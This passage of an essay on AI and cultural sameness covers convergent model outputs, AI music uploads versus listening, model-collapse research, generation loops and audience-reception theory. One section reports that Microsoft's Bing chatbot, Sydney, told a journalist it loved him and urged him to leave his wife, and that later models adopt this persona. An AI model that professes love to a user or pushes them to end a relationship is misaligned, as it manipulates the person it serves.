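The first two rows come from Schaeffer and colleagues and the others from Jiang and colleagues. The two teams used the same scoring software but not exactly the same requests, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the answers from some pairs of models are hardly more alike than two different ideas. The evidence that a single model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that all models are converging on the same answers.

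Schaeffer and colleagues still found a real effect. Between 20 and 32 percent of their pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the pairs in one of the original tests. In their own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by paying people online to write answers, but dropped the results because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

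In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compare stories by models with stories by people. They took 44 prompts and popular stories people had posted in response from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and gave the same prompts to ten models. For each story, software then picked which of two others was closer to it in plot and theme. Its choices agreed with those of human judges 82 percent of the time.

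The software picked another person's story over a model's as the closer match to a human-written story only 30.8 percent of the time. For most of the larger models, it picked a second story by the same model as the closer match 80 to 90 percent of the time. The models' stories also resembled one another more than they resembled people's stories.

A person's story can be closer to a model's than to another person's if the model's story is near the average. If one person's story is at 0 on a line, another's at 10 and a model's at 5, the model's story is 5 away from each person's, while the two people's stories are 10 apart. D K and Hatzel think the largest models write something like this average story. If they are right, a library of such stories would be much less varied than a human one, even if each story were a good imitation of human fiction. However, the stories studied were only 200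 to 300 words long, and a novel gives a writer more room to depart from the average.

Answers from newer models don't seem to be any less alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different companies. One task asked for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a shoe. The average distance between models' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues used, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues scored each list of uses as a single text, so if newer models write longer lists or format them in the same way, that could account for part of the larger drop.

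### Where the sameness comes from

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Many researchers blamed this second stage for the loss of variety in the model's output, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that it mostly exposes and strengthens tendencies the model already had.

Researchers trained a small model to follow instructions, using examples that included metaphors but none about the topics to be tested. For most of those topics, the model still came to use certain comparisons more than others. The researchers then added one example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not use that comparison, and 48 percent of its metaphors about time still compared it to a river. It began to use the sandwich comparison only after training on five to seven copies of the example.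 By contrast, a single example of a comparison the model already tended to use made that comparison much more common.

The later training still has an effect. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review, cites research in which people wrote less varied essays with a fully trained model than with a model that had only learned to continue text.

If Fortier and colleagues are right, the sameness can be explained without monopoly or advertising. A public institution that trained a model on the same writing would probably get many of the same favorites. But the model doesn't simply repeat whatever is most common, since a preliminary check found that frequency in the training text alone could not predict which comparison the model would favor.

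### When many people use the same models

A model can produce variety that its users never see. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among time metaphors that used a single comparison, 85.1 percent compared time to a river. If two people each ask for one metaphor and get a random answer from that collection, both will get a river about 72 percent of the time (0.851² ≈ 0.72). Someone who asks ten times has about an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one alternative (1 − 0.851¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). How similar people's writing becomes therefore depends partly on whether they take the first answer.

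The best-known experiment on this is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's 2024 study of 293 story writers, mentioned earlier. Patel and colleagues report that judges found the stories written with AI-generated ideas more creative and better written than stories by people who worked alone. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, even though the stories as a group became less varied.

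The effect may grow with the number of texts. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* reports that each new essay in a collection adds less variety than the one before, and that the decline is faster when a model writes the essays. A teacher might find the first three AI-written essays fresh but would see the same points repeated across three hundred.

Most of these tests probably exaggerate how similar the results are in everyday use, because they give every model the same request. A father who asks for a bedtime story about his daughter's lost rabbit supplies details that nobody else will. His story may still have the same plot as thousands of others, but the details could be what his daughter cares about.

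Similarity scores also don't show who is changing. If a writer in Lagos and a writer in Ohio both use a chatbot and their essays become more alike, each may have moved toward the other, or the Nigerian may have adopted American habits while the American changed nothing. The second outcome is closer to what Sahoo expects, given whose writing dominates the training data. To test this, researchers would need to compare each person's writing from before and after they began using AI.

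### Can companies restore the variety?

Changing the request reduces repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, so some of the extra variety may be new wording for the same ideas. D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their choices more random, did little to make their stories more varied.

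Other methods change how the model works. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) presents a technique that increased the measured variety of meaning by 85 to 167 percent. In a small user study, 11 of 16 people were willing to use the technique's strong version for several tasks, compared with 3 of 16 for the ordinary systems. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests undoing some of the later training by returning part of a model to its earlier state. If Fortier and colleagues are right, this can recover variety that the later training removed, but not variety the model never had.

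A company could build such methods into its chatbot so that users didn't have to do anything, but it may have little reason to. A man who asks for a wedding toast sees one good toast and doesn't know that a thousand other people got nearly the same one. He has nothing to complain about unless he hears it at another wedding. Repetition across users mostly affects audiences, so it is less likely to annoy the paying customer than repetition within one conversation.

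### Uploads and listening

Music has unusually good data on how much AI-made work exists and how much of it people hear. Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *75000 AI generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* puts the figure at 60,000 in January 2026 and 75,000 in April. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the daily number had reached nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all tracks Deezer received on its busiest days.

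The same tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to these tracks makes up only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on the service. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports similar figures from an Apple executive, who said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks Apple Music received were entirely AI-made but that they drew less than 0.5 percent of listening.

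The comparison between uploads and listening is weak evidence that people don't want AI music. Uploads are all new to the service, while listening includes decades of familiar songs, so most new human-made tracks also get very few plays. Deezer also doesn't recommend AI tracks to its listeners. A fair test would promote new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human artists equally, then compare how often people finish or replay them.

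The difference between AI's share of uploads and its share of listening also affects how regulators should measure cultural disempowerment. Sahoo's proposed index weights works by their share of attention. By that measure, music on Deezer is still at least 97 percent human, while a count of uploads could put it below half on the busiest days. Attention is the better guide to how AI is affecting culture now, because a song that nobody plays hardly affects anyone. Uploads are still a useful warning, since a service could start recommending AI tracks and would already have millions to choose from.

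The evidence for video and text is thinner. Barmack writes that OpenAI's video generator Sora could produce an almost limitless supply of astonishing clips, but that not many people wanted to watch them. The estimate of AI use in biomedical abstracts described earlier isn't comparable to Deezer's count of entirely machine-made tracks, because a scientist who has a chatbot polish a paragraph is still the author.

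### What human makers have lost so far

AI tracks do not yet seem to be reducing the number of other tracks that people upload. Deezer received about 60,000 AI tracks a day in January 2026, or 39 percent of its uploads, and about 75,000 a day in April, or about 44 percent. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also reports the April share. These figures imply that Deezer received about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and about 95,000 in April. Three months is a short time, though, and musicians can keep uploading songs long after their music stops earning them a living.

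AI tracks could reduce musicians' income even if nobody stops making music. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of royalty money by share of streams, so every paid stream of an AI track leaves less for everyone else. On Deezer, the loss is small so far. AI tracks get at most about 3 percent of streams, and if Deezer detects 85 percent of those as fraudulent and refuses to pay for them, AI tracks receive less than half a percent of the pool (4.5 of every 974.5 paid streams). On a service with the same share of AI streams that caught no fraud, they would receive up to about 3 percent.

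The forecasts are much worse. Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. AI tracks would need more than fifty times their current share of paid streams for dilution alone to cost musicians on Deezer a quarter of their royalties. Revenue "at risk" is not revenue already lost, and CISAC's members, which collect royalties for creators, have an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

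Still, streaming royalties are only part of what musicians earn. A composer who writes music for advertisements can lose a job to an AI generator without any change in Deezer's figures. The client only needs the public to accept thirty seconds of AI music, even if they don't like it. Sahoo wants developers of creative AI to share licensing revenue so that people can still make a living from cultural work. Regulators would have to track commissions and fees as well as streams to know whether such a rule was working.

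## Training on machine-made content

An AI song that nobody plays takes almost nothing from musicians' royalties, but it can influence later music if a company collects it as training data. Companies gather much of that data from the web, so new models partly learn from the output of old ones. When this happens repeatedly, models can lose rare content and then variety, which is called model collapse.

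### How variety shrinks

Suppose the tempos of songs follow a bell curve. A programmer fits a curve to 100 songs, draws 100 new tempos from it, throws the old ones away and fits a new curve to the new tempos. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures how far the tempos lie from the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is. The fitted variance (the average squared distance from the middle) therefore comes out slightly too small, at 99/100 of the true value on average. After 100 rounds, the share of the variance that remains is on average

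0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A few high-variance runs pull that average up, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent of its variance. The programmer can correct the error by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the average variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter, not the average, since nobody can afford to train thousands of lines of large models and average them. The middle of the curve also drifts, so separate runs end up at different tempos, much as different songs became hits in Salganik's separate worlds.

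Rare styles can disappear altogether. If 2 percent of songs are sea shanties, a sample of 100 songs contains none with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the programmer keeps only that sample, shanties can't return, because a model that copies the proportions in its data will never produce a style the data lacks. Shanties that survive the first round can still disappear in a later one, and the chance that they are gone after ten rounds is about 70 percent. Eventually only one style will remain, and there is a 2 percent chance that it will be shanties.

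More data makes these losses much slower. With 10,000 songs in each round, the bell curve keeps 99 percent of its variance after 100 rounds. Suresh and colleagues find that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text. If shanties make up 2 percent of a million songs, there are 20,000 of them, and they are safe for a very long time. By the same mathematics, a village style with only three recordings has about a 60 percent chance of vanishing within ten rounds, however large the rest of the collection is.

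Biologists use the same model for genes in a small population and call the process drift. A gene can vanish by chance without being any worse than its rivals. Drift alone therefore doesn't confirm Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that cultural variants will spread because they suit machines. For the prediction to hold, AI models would have to copy some variants more readily than others.

### The first demonstrations

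Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of training on machine-made text, using a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text with a score called perplexity, where lower is better. The first model scored 34, and later ones did 20 to 28 points worse. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

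Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare content, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original. They attribute collapse mainly to chance in sampling, as in the shanty example, but also to models that are too simple for the data and training methods that fit them imperfectly. In their experiments, later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

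Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar loops with pictures of faces and handwritten digits. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. When each model trained only on the previous model's pictures, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with every generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

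They then set the models to favor high-quality pictures, as people do when they post the best of four. The pictures stayed realistic, but their variety fell even faster, which someone looking at them one at a time would have missed.

Keeping the original photographs in the training data slowed the decline in these experiments but didn't stop it. Adding enough new photographs in every generation stopped it, and a modest amount of machine-made data could then help.

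### Keeping the human works

In the harshest of these experiments, each generation's data replaced everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Human works stay online and machine-made ones pile up beside them. They compared the two cases mathematically for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. In each round, the current model labels *T* examples, with random noise of variance σ². If the new data replace the old, the expected error after *n* rounds is

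σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If all the data accumulate, it is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

By round *i*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum of these terms in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle row shows what Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe as a halfway case, where the data grow every round but contain nothing made by people.

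| What each model learns from | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest machine-made data | 10 | 100 |
| Only machine-made data, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All human and machine-made data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and equally variable, that each round adds the same number of examples (at least *d* + 2), and that nobody discards anything. Real generative models are far more complicated than linear regression, so the experiments matter more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose when they replaced the data but stayed level or fell when they let the data accumulate. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from machines.)

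With faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The models still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. This loss matters more for culture than the bound does. A model that handled 99 percent of works well and the other 1 percent very badly would have a low average error, and that 1 percent could include all of a small community's songs.

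### The dispute since then

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one of the MAD experiments, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the plateau in the same graph as evidence against collapse.

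Rylan Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He and his coauthors expect no catastrophic decline in models trained on a growing mix of human and machine-made data. But they concede that they expect rare content to be lost, which matters most here, and they think it unclear how much and how quickly. As far as they knew, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects anything except average error.

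The shanty example suggests one possible answer. If nine later rounds each add 100 machine-made songs, none of them shanties, the two original shanties are still in the data, but their share falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A company could reverse this by searching its archive for shanties and giving them more weight, but someone would have to know they were missing.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a proof that a training set with as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can reach a point where adding more data no longer improves the model. This is compatible with a bounded error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

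AI models have become far more capable since 2023, while the web has filled with machine-made text. The prediction that they would become useless has failed so far. Developers also use synthetic data on purpose, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for language models that uses only synthetic data. The experiments on collapse suggest why this can work. In those with the worst collapse, each model learned from an unchecked sample of the previous model's output. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites evidence that outside information can prevent the decline, either from fresh real data or from a verifier that checks each example before a model learns from it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can learn only from another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other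 model learns only from stable sources.

Verifiers work best where answers are right or wrong, as with proofs and code. No program can check whether a lullaby in a rare dialect is good, and a filter that selects for well-edited standard prose might throw the lullaby out and keep a fluent machine-made imitation. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns of this and predicts that models will become narrow long before they produce gibberish. It argues that speakers of languages with little written material have the most to lose. Filtering that protects the average model could therefore speed up the loss of rare content.

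Using many different models may help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from only a few sources. If so, competition between AI companies would protect variety only if they trained their models on different material.

It is not known how much rare content today's commercial models have lost. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the published evidence on recent models mixed, and notes that most companies don't disclose the extent to which they filter synthetic content out of their training data. Outsiders could check for losses without this information by testing each new model on the same collection of rare material, such as regional proverbs or minor verse forms. They would need to ask for each item directly and also measure how often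 it appears unprompted, because a model may be able to produce a proverb when asked but hardly ever use it otherwise.

### Loops without retraining

Variety can also disappear without any change to the models. For a 2025 paper in the journal *Patterns*, Arend Hintze and colleagues set up a loop in which an image generator made a picture from a prompt, a second model described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. They ran it many times from very different starting prompts, and nearly all the runs drifted toward about a dozen familiar motifs, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors. One run began with a prime minister trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal and ended with an empty formal room.

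A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical. A peace deal disappears early because it is hard to see in a picture, while a lighthouse lasts because it is easy to draw and to name. Runs with different starting points end with the same few motifs, so the process is selecting motifs that survive being captioned and redrawn, rather than drifting at random.

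Something similar happens when people retell stories. In experiments that he first published in 1920, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American ghost story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The story became shorter and more conventional, and canoes became boats. Bartlett's readers changed the story toward what was familiar in England, and readers elsewhere would presumably have changed it toward what was familiar to them. But if people everywhere use the same two models, their pictures may all drift toward the same images, such as a lighthouse.

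A closed loop of 100 steps is also unusual. Most people stop after a picture or two, and they can reject a boring one. The result matters more for automated work, where one AI system summarizes a report, another turns the summary into slides and a third writes an article from the slides. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) finds that watching what happens when a model repeatedly regenerates a work can reveal something about the model's training data.

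### Sydney and the glue pizza

Outside the laboratory, the best-known loops involved news coverage. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the conversation, other users posted alarming ones of their own, and Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot. The transcripts stayed online, where other companies could collect them as training data. That could explain why, as Kulveit and colleagues observed, later models adopt the Sydney persona so easily.

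This is fairly good evidence that a character can pass from one model to another through training data, since Microsoft restricted the original and other companies had no reason to want a copy. It is weaker evidence that Sydney spread because it suited machines. People found the conversations fascinating and wrote so much about them that any model trained on the web would have had many examples of Sydney in its training data. Science fiction about lovesick and threatening computers was also in training data long before 2023. A better test would be whether later models imitated Sydney more readily than a dull chatbot persona that had received just as much coverage.

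Google's advice to put glue on pizza took a similar route. An AI answer repeated an old Reddit joke, a journalist wrote an article about it, and further AI answers drew on the article. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit says the article got into training data. It may have, but an AI system that cites an article has usually just found it with a search engine. If that happened here, the loop needed no retraining, and Google could have ended it by blocking a page.

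The glue case, unlike Sydney, shows the loss of a human filter. People had read the joke for 11 years without passing it on as cooking advice, because they could tell it was a joke. The AI system couldn't tell, so it passed the recipe on. A strange variant needs that filter to be gone in order to spread, but the case doesn't show that strange variants do better than sensible ones.

The cross-hatching in the MAD experiments is a clearer example of a trait that spreads through machine reproduction. Nobody wanted it and no audience rewarded it, but it grew stronger because each model copied it from the last and exaggerated it. It also appeared, more weakly, when the original photographs stayed in the training data. This comes close to the prediction that a style can persist although hardly anyone wants it, which the older critics had no reason to make. But nobody was choosing the pictures in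 this loop, and a company that noticed the pattern would try to remove it. A flaw that people couldn't see, such as a slight preference for one kind of ending, would have a better chance of lasting.

### Imitating hits and imitating everything

Songwriters in Adorno's account also learned from earlier songs, and their work became more alike. But they copied hits, so a song had to please listeners before it could influence other songs. Recommenders likewise learn from what people play. A generative model can learn from any file its developers collect, whether or not anyone has enjoyed it. If a company trained a music generator on everything Deezer receives on its busiest days, more than half of the examples would be AI tracks, which hardly anyone listens to. The older accounts don't describe how one work could influence another without a listener in between.

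In writing about machines that read one another's text, the critic Davin Heckman grants that radio, film and television had already replaced many folk practices with commercial ones. He thinks the difference now is that the same systems distribute messages, record how people respond, analyze the records and write the next messages. Platforms that sell attention already did all of this except write the messages. Now that systems can do that too, the loop can continue without a human author.

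The research on collapse also gives a reason to doubt that culture can stop depending on people. Models that learn only from unchecked machine output get worse, so AI companies still need some human work. The dispute over accumulation affects how strong this dependence is. If Alemohammad and colleagues are right that models need fresh human data in every generation, the companies will keep needing living people to make new things. If Gerstgrasser and colleagues are right that the old data are enough, the companies need only an archive, which, as Schaeffer and Kazdan point out, the leading ones already have. An archive can keep a model from forgetting older work without giving people any influence over what is made later.

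A model can lose variety without culture losing any. If language models could no longer write in a particular dialect, people who speak it would still use it with their children. Suppose people write 1,000 songs a year, 20 of them shanties, and AI adds another 1,000 with no shanties. The share of shanties falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, but people still write 20 a year, although these are harder to find.

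The loss becomes real when people depend on models to learn a style or work in it. A teenager who asks a chatbot to help write a song in her grandmother's dialect, and gets something close to the standard language, may decide that the dialect isn't suitable for songs. If she posts the standard version, the next model learns from that too. Her grandmother could correct the chatbot's version, but only if the teenager still asks her. Researchers would have to follow communities that use AI to different degrees, and record what young people can still sing, write or say without it, to find out how common this is.

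## What audiences do with what they are given

Critics of Adorno and Horkheimer have long argued that people interpret, resist and reuse films, novels and television instead of absorbing their messages. Scholars call this the active audience view. Likewise, a teenager who asks a chatbot for a song in her grandmother's dialect and gets something bland can rewrite it, or perform it as a joke at a family party. If the critics are right, nobody can tell what a work does to people by studying only the work and the company that sold it.

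### Three ways to hear the same news report

The British cultural theorist Stuart Hall gave this view its best-known form in *Encoding/Decoding* (1980). Hall points out that a broadcaster can't transmit an event itself. It has to turn the event into a story with words and pictures, which he calls encoding. Viewers then decode the story, using their own knowledge and beliefs to make sense of it, and they may not arrive at the meaning the broadcaster intended.

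Suppose a news report says that everyone must accept lower pay, in the national interest, to bring down inflation. A viewer in what Hall calls the dominant position takes this as intended and agrees. A viewer in the negotiated position agrees in general but makes exceptions, like a worker who thinks the country needs wage restraint but still goes on strike for better pay. A viewer in the oppositional position understands the intended meaning but reads "national interest" as "class interest".

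Hall thought that encoding limits the possible readings of a program, and that people's readings form clusters instead of varying at random. He also called the three positions hypothetical and said researchers needed to test them.

### Romance readers, *Dallas* viewers and the women of Decatur

In *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway studied women who bought romance novels, which follow a fairly strict formula, from a bookstore in a midwestern town she called Smithton. Knowt's *Women Read the Romance*, a set of study notes on a related article, reports that Radway did 60 hours of interviews. She talked at length with the bookstore clerk Dorothy Evans and 16 regular customers, and 42 women filled in a questionnaire.

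Radway asked the women about the novels, but they kept talking about the act of reading, which gave them time to themselves, away from the demands of husbands and children. *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* (2022) summarizes her finding that the women's place in society shaped what they wanted from a novel, but that they used reading to resist that place. Their resistance was limited because reading also restored their energy for the same marriages, so publishers could sell them an escape for years without anything at home having to change.

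Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz ran a larger comparison using *Dallas*, an American soap opera about a rich oil family. They had 50 groups of three couples watch an episode and discuss it. There were ten groups from each of five communities: Israeli Arabs, Russian immigrants to Israel, Moroccan immigrants and their children, kibbutz members, and Americans in Los Angeles. Liebes explains in *Once Upon a Time, in Dallas* that the comparison mattered because people who call the spread of American television cultural imperialism assume that the programs carry an American message and that foreign viewers receive it.

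The groups did not all understand the story the same way. *The Export of Meaning* (Liebes and Katz, 1990) describes an Arab group discussing an episode in which Sue Ellen leaves her husband and moves in with her former lover and his father. The group said she had gone home to her own father. *Interacting With "Dallas"* (Katz and Liebes, 1990) reports that viewers used the program as a "forum" for thinking about who they were. Some searched it for manipulative messages, and some worked out the formulas behind the plots. These viewers noticed the formulas and could still enjoy the program, which is a problem for Adorno's claim that the industry had to hide them.

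The groups may have been more thoughtful than people usually are in front of a television, because researchers had invited them to talk. Liebes and Katz, in *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, found that viewers overseas seemed more involved in the program than Americans were, so coming from another culture didn't make them detached.

For *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz's earlier book with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, interviewers asked some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent changes in what they bought, wore, watched and thought, and then tried to find the people who had influenced them. Friends and relatives often seemed to matter more than advertisements or broadcasts. Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that ideas tend to travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow a subject closely, and then from them to everyone else. But the study relied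 on the women's memories of what had influenced them, and people probably remember a friend's advice better than an advertisement.

### Interpretation without control

Two later writers emphasized what people make out of commercial culture. John Fiske's *Understanding Popular Culture* (1989) describes people who tore their jeans to reject the clean, conventional look. Henry Jenkins's *Textual Poachers* (1992) describes *Star Trek* fans who wrote and shared their own stories about the characters. Yet Fiske notes that manufacturers soon sold jeans already torn, and Jenkins acknowledges that fans had very little influence on what studios made.

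Being free to interpret a work does not give people control over which works get made. Todd Gitlin made a similar point in his 1978 essay *Media Sociology*, arguing that Katz and Lazarsfeld had taken the available choices for granted. Researchers can find out which friend recommended a film to a woman without asking why those were the films on offer. Hall largely agreed. He thought audiences' reactions fed back into production, but in a skewed way, and that production remained the more powerful stage.

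Dorothy Evans is a partial exception. Knowt notes that editors and writers relied on her to read manuscripts, and that the trade used her sales predictions when distributing romances. She had this influence because she knew what would sell, and her customers had it only through her.

Adorno eventually conceded that audiences keep some independence. His late essay "Free Time" describes a study by his institute in Frankfurt of how Germans received the 1966 wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg. Magazines and broadcasters had covered the wedding extensively, and the researchers expected the public to give it the same importance. People enjoyed it as a unique event, but when interviewers asked about its political significance, many of them were realistic and critical. Adorno concluded that people consume what the culture industry offers "with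 a kind of reservation", and that their real interests can still lead them to resist it within limits.

He was careful not to claim too much. He gave no proportions, and the institute had postponed its full analysis. The concession is also about what people believe, not what the industry offers them. Viewers who privately doubt that a royal wedding matters have still watched it, which gives a broadcaster that counts viewers a reason to cover the next one.

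### What a recommender learns from a skeptic

A recommender makes this problem worse because it learns mostly from what people watch, not from what they think of it. Hall's dominant and oppositional viewers would leave the same viewing record, so someone who watches a politician's speech to the end in order to mock it may get more speeches by the same politician.

*CLEAR* (2026) presents a system that shows people the interests it has inferred and lets them correct the list. Of the interests that people rejected, 41 percent reflected things they had viewed without personal interest, and 29 percent were only passing interests. These figures don't show how often the system was wrong overall, but they do show that watching something is a poor sign of agreeing with it.

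Many people know this and try to train their feeds. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a lab experiment in which participants, even older ones, behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a user who avoids clicking on some things she likes so that the system will recommend better ones later. In its example, the platform also gets more clicks. This kind of resistance improves people's feeds but gives the platform no reason to change how it makes money.

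Fans can also act together. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who add a little-known artist's song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions, so that a recommender trained on those playlists will suggest it to strangers. They found that the tactic could work on a model released by a major streaming service. This gives listeners some influence over what spreads, although a record label with enough accounts could use the tactic too.

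Platforms offer buttons that let people change their recommendations without having to trick the algorithm. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts. They had accounts watch videos on one topic, then copied those histories onto new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed when accounts kept watching them, 16 percent when accounts skipped them, and 4.75 percent when accounts pressed the button, which is about what an account with no history would see. In further tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs.

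The unwanted topic often came back later. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) says this could happen within minutes after an account stopped pressing the button, and quotes one of the researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, as saying that a button that doesn't do what it promises violates EU law. But the accounts had done more than stop objecting. They had started watching the topic again, which could mean that a person had changed her mind. The finding is more worrying for someone trying to give up gambling, who wouldn't want one bad evening to cancel weeks of refusals. (Betting videos did return less often than cooking videos.)

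The results for YouTube are worse. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a randomized experiment in which even the most effective controls prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that the "Not interested" button was the best way to clear a topic from the homepage, but that nothing significantly reduced it on the pages where videos play. Nearly half of the people surveyed didn't know the button existed. Mozilla also gave some volunteers a more convenient button, which roughly doubled how often they gave feedback without reducing how much they watched, so platforms could give people more say with little loss of viewing.

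Controls over AI-made videos are at an early stage. PC Gamer's *Inundated with slop, TikTok tests feature* describes a setting that lets people "see less" AI content but doesn't remove it from their feeds. Indicator argues that if enough people opted out, the makers of slop would lose their audience and their reason to produce it. That would give audiences control over what gets made, which interpretation alone doesn't provide. But opting out requires reliable labels, and Indicator found platforms far behind on their promises to label AI content.

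### Prompts and private works

Someone who prompts a generator does more than interpret, because the prompt produces a new work. Whether they are its author depends on how much of the work they decide. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give people enough control to count as authors, although people can own what they add or rearrange. A man who types "sad country song" chooses a mood and a genre, and the model supplies nearly everything else. A singer decides much more if she rejects forty versions, rewrites the chorus and records it herself.

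Adorno would probably have called most prompting "pseudo-activity". In "Free Time", he uses the term for activities that make people feel productive but leave society unchanged, and he dismisses amateur poems and pictures as things others could do better. That dismissal is unfair to a father who makes a silly song for his daughter, since he isn't competing with professionals. But Adorno's argument about power still applies, because the father controls only his own song, not a company's model that supplies melodies to everyone.

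Someone who hears a song made only for them has nobody else to argue with about it, and the same is true of a private conversation with a chatbot. The *Dallas* viewers worked out what an episode meant partly by talking to one another. If a service generated a different episode for every household, neighbors could compare plots but couldn't disagree about what Sue Ellen had done. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing some groups a single AI-made episode and others a personalized version for each member, then counting how often people challenge one another's interpretations.

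People can resist without a group, though. Few of the Smithton women knew one another before Radway brought them together, yet they had already found their own uses for romances. But they read many of the same books, and Evans heard enough of their complaints to tell editors what readers disliked. When a company generates private works for each person, only that company can see what everyone is rejecting.

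### When a chatbot joins the conversation

Katz and Lazarsfeld's findings were reassuring because broadcasters didn't control the friends who passed on and interpreted their messages. A chatbot can now fill that role, and recent experiments have measured how persuasive chatbots are.

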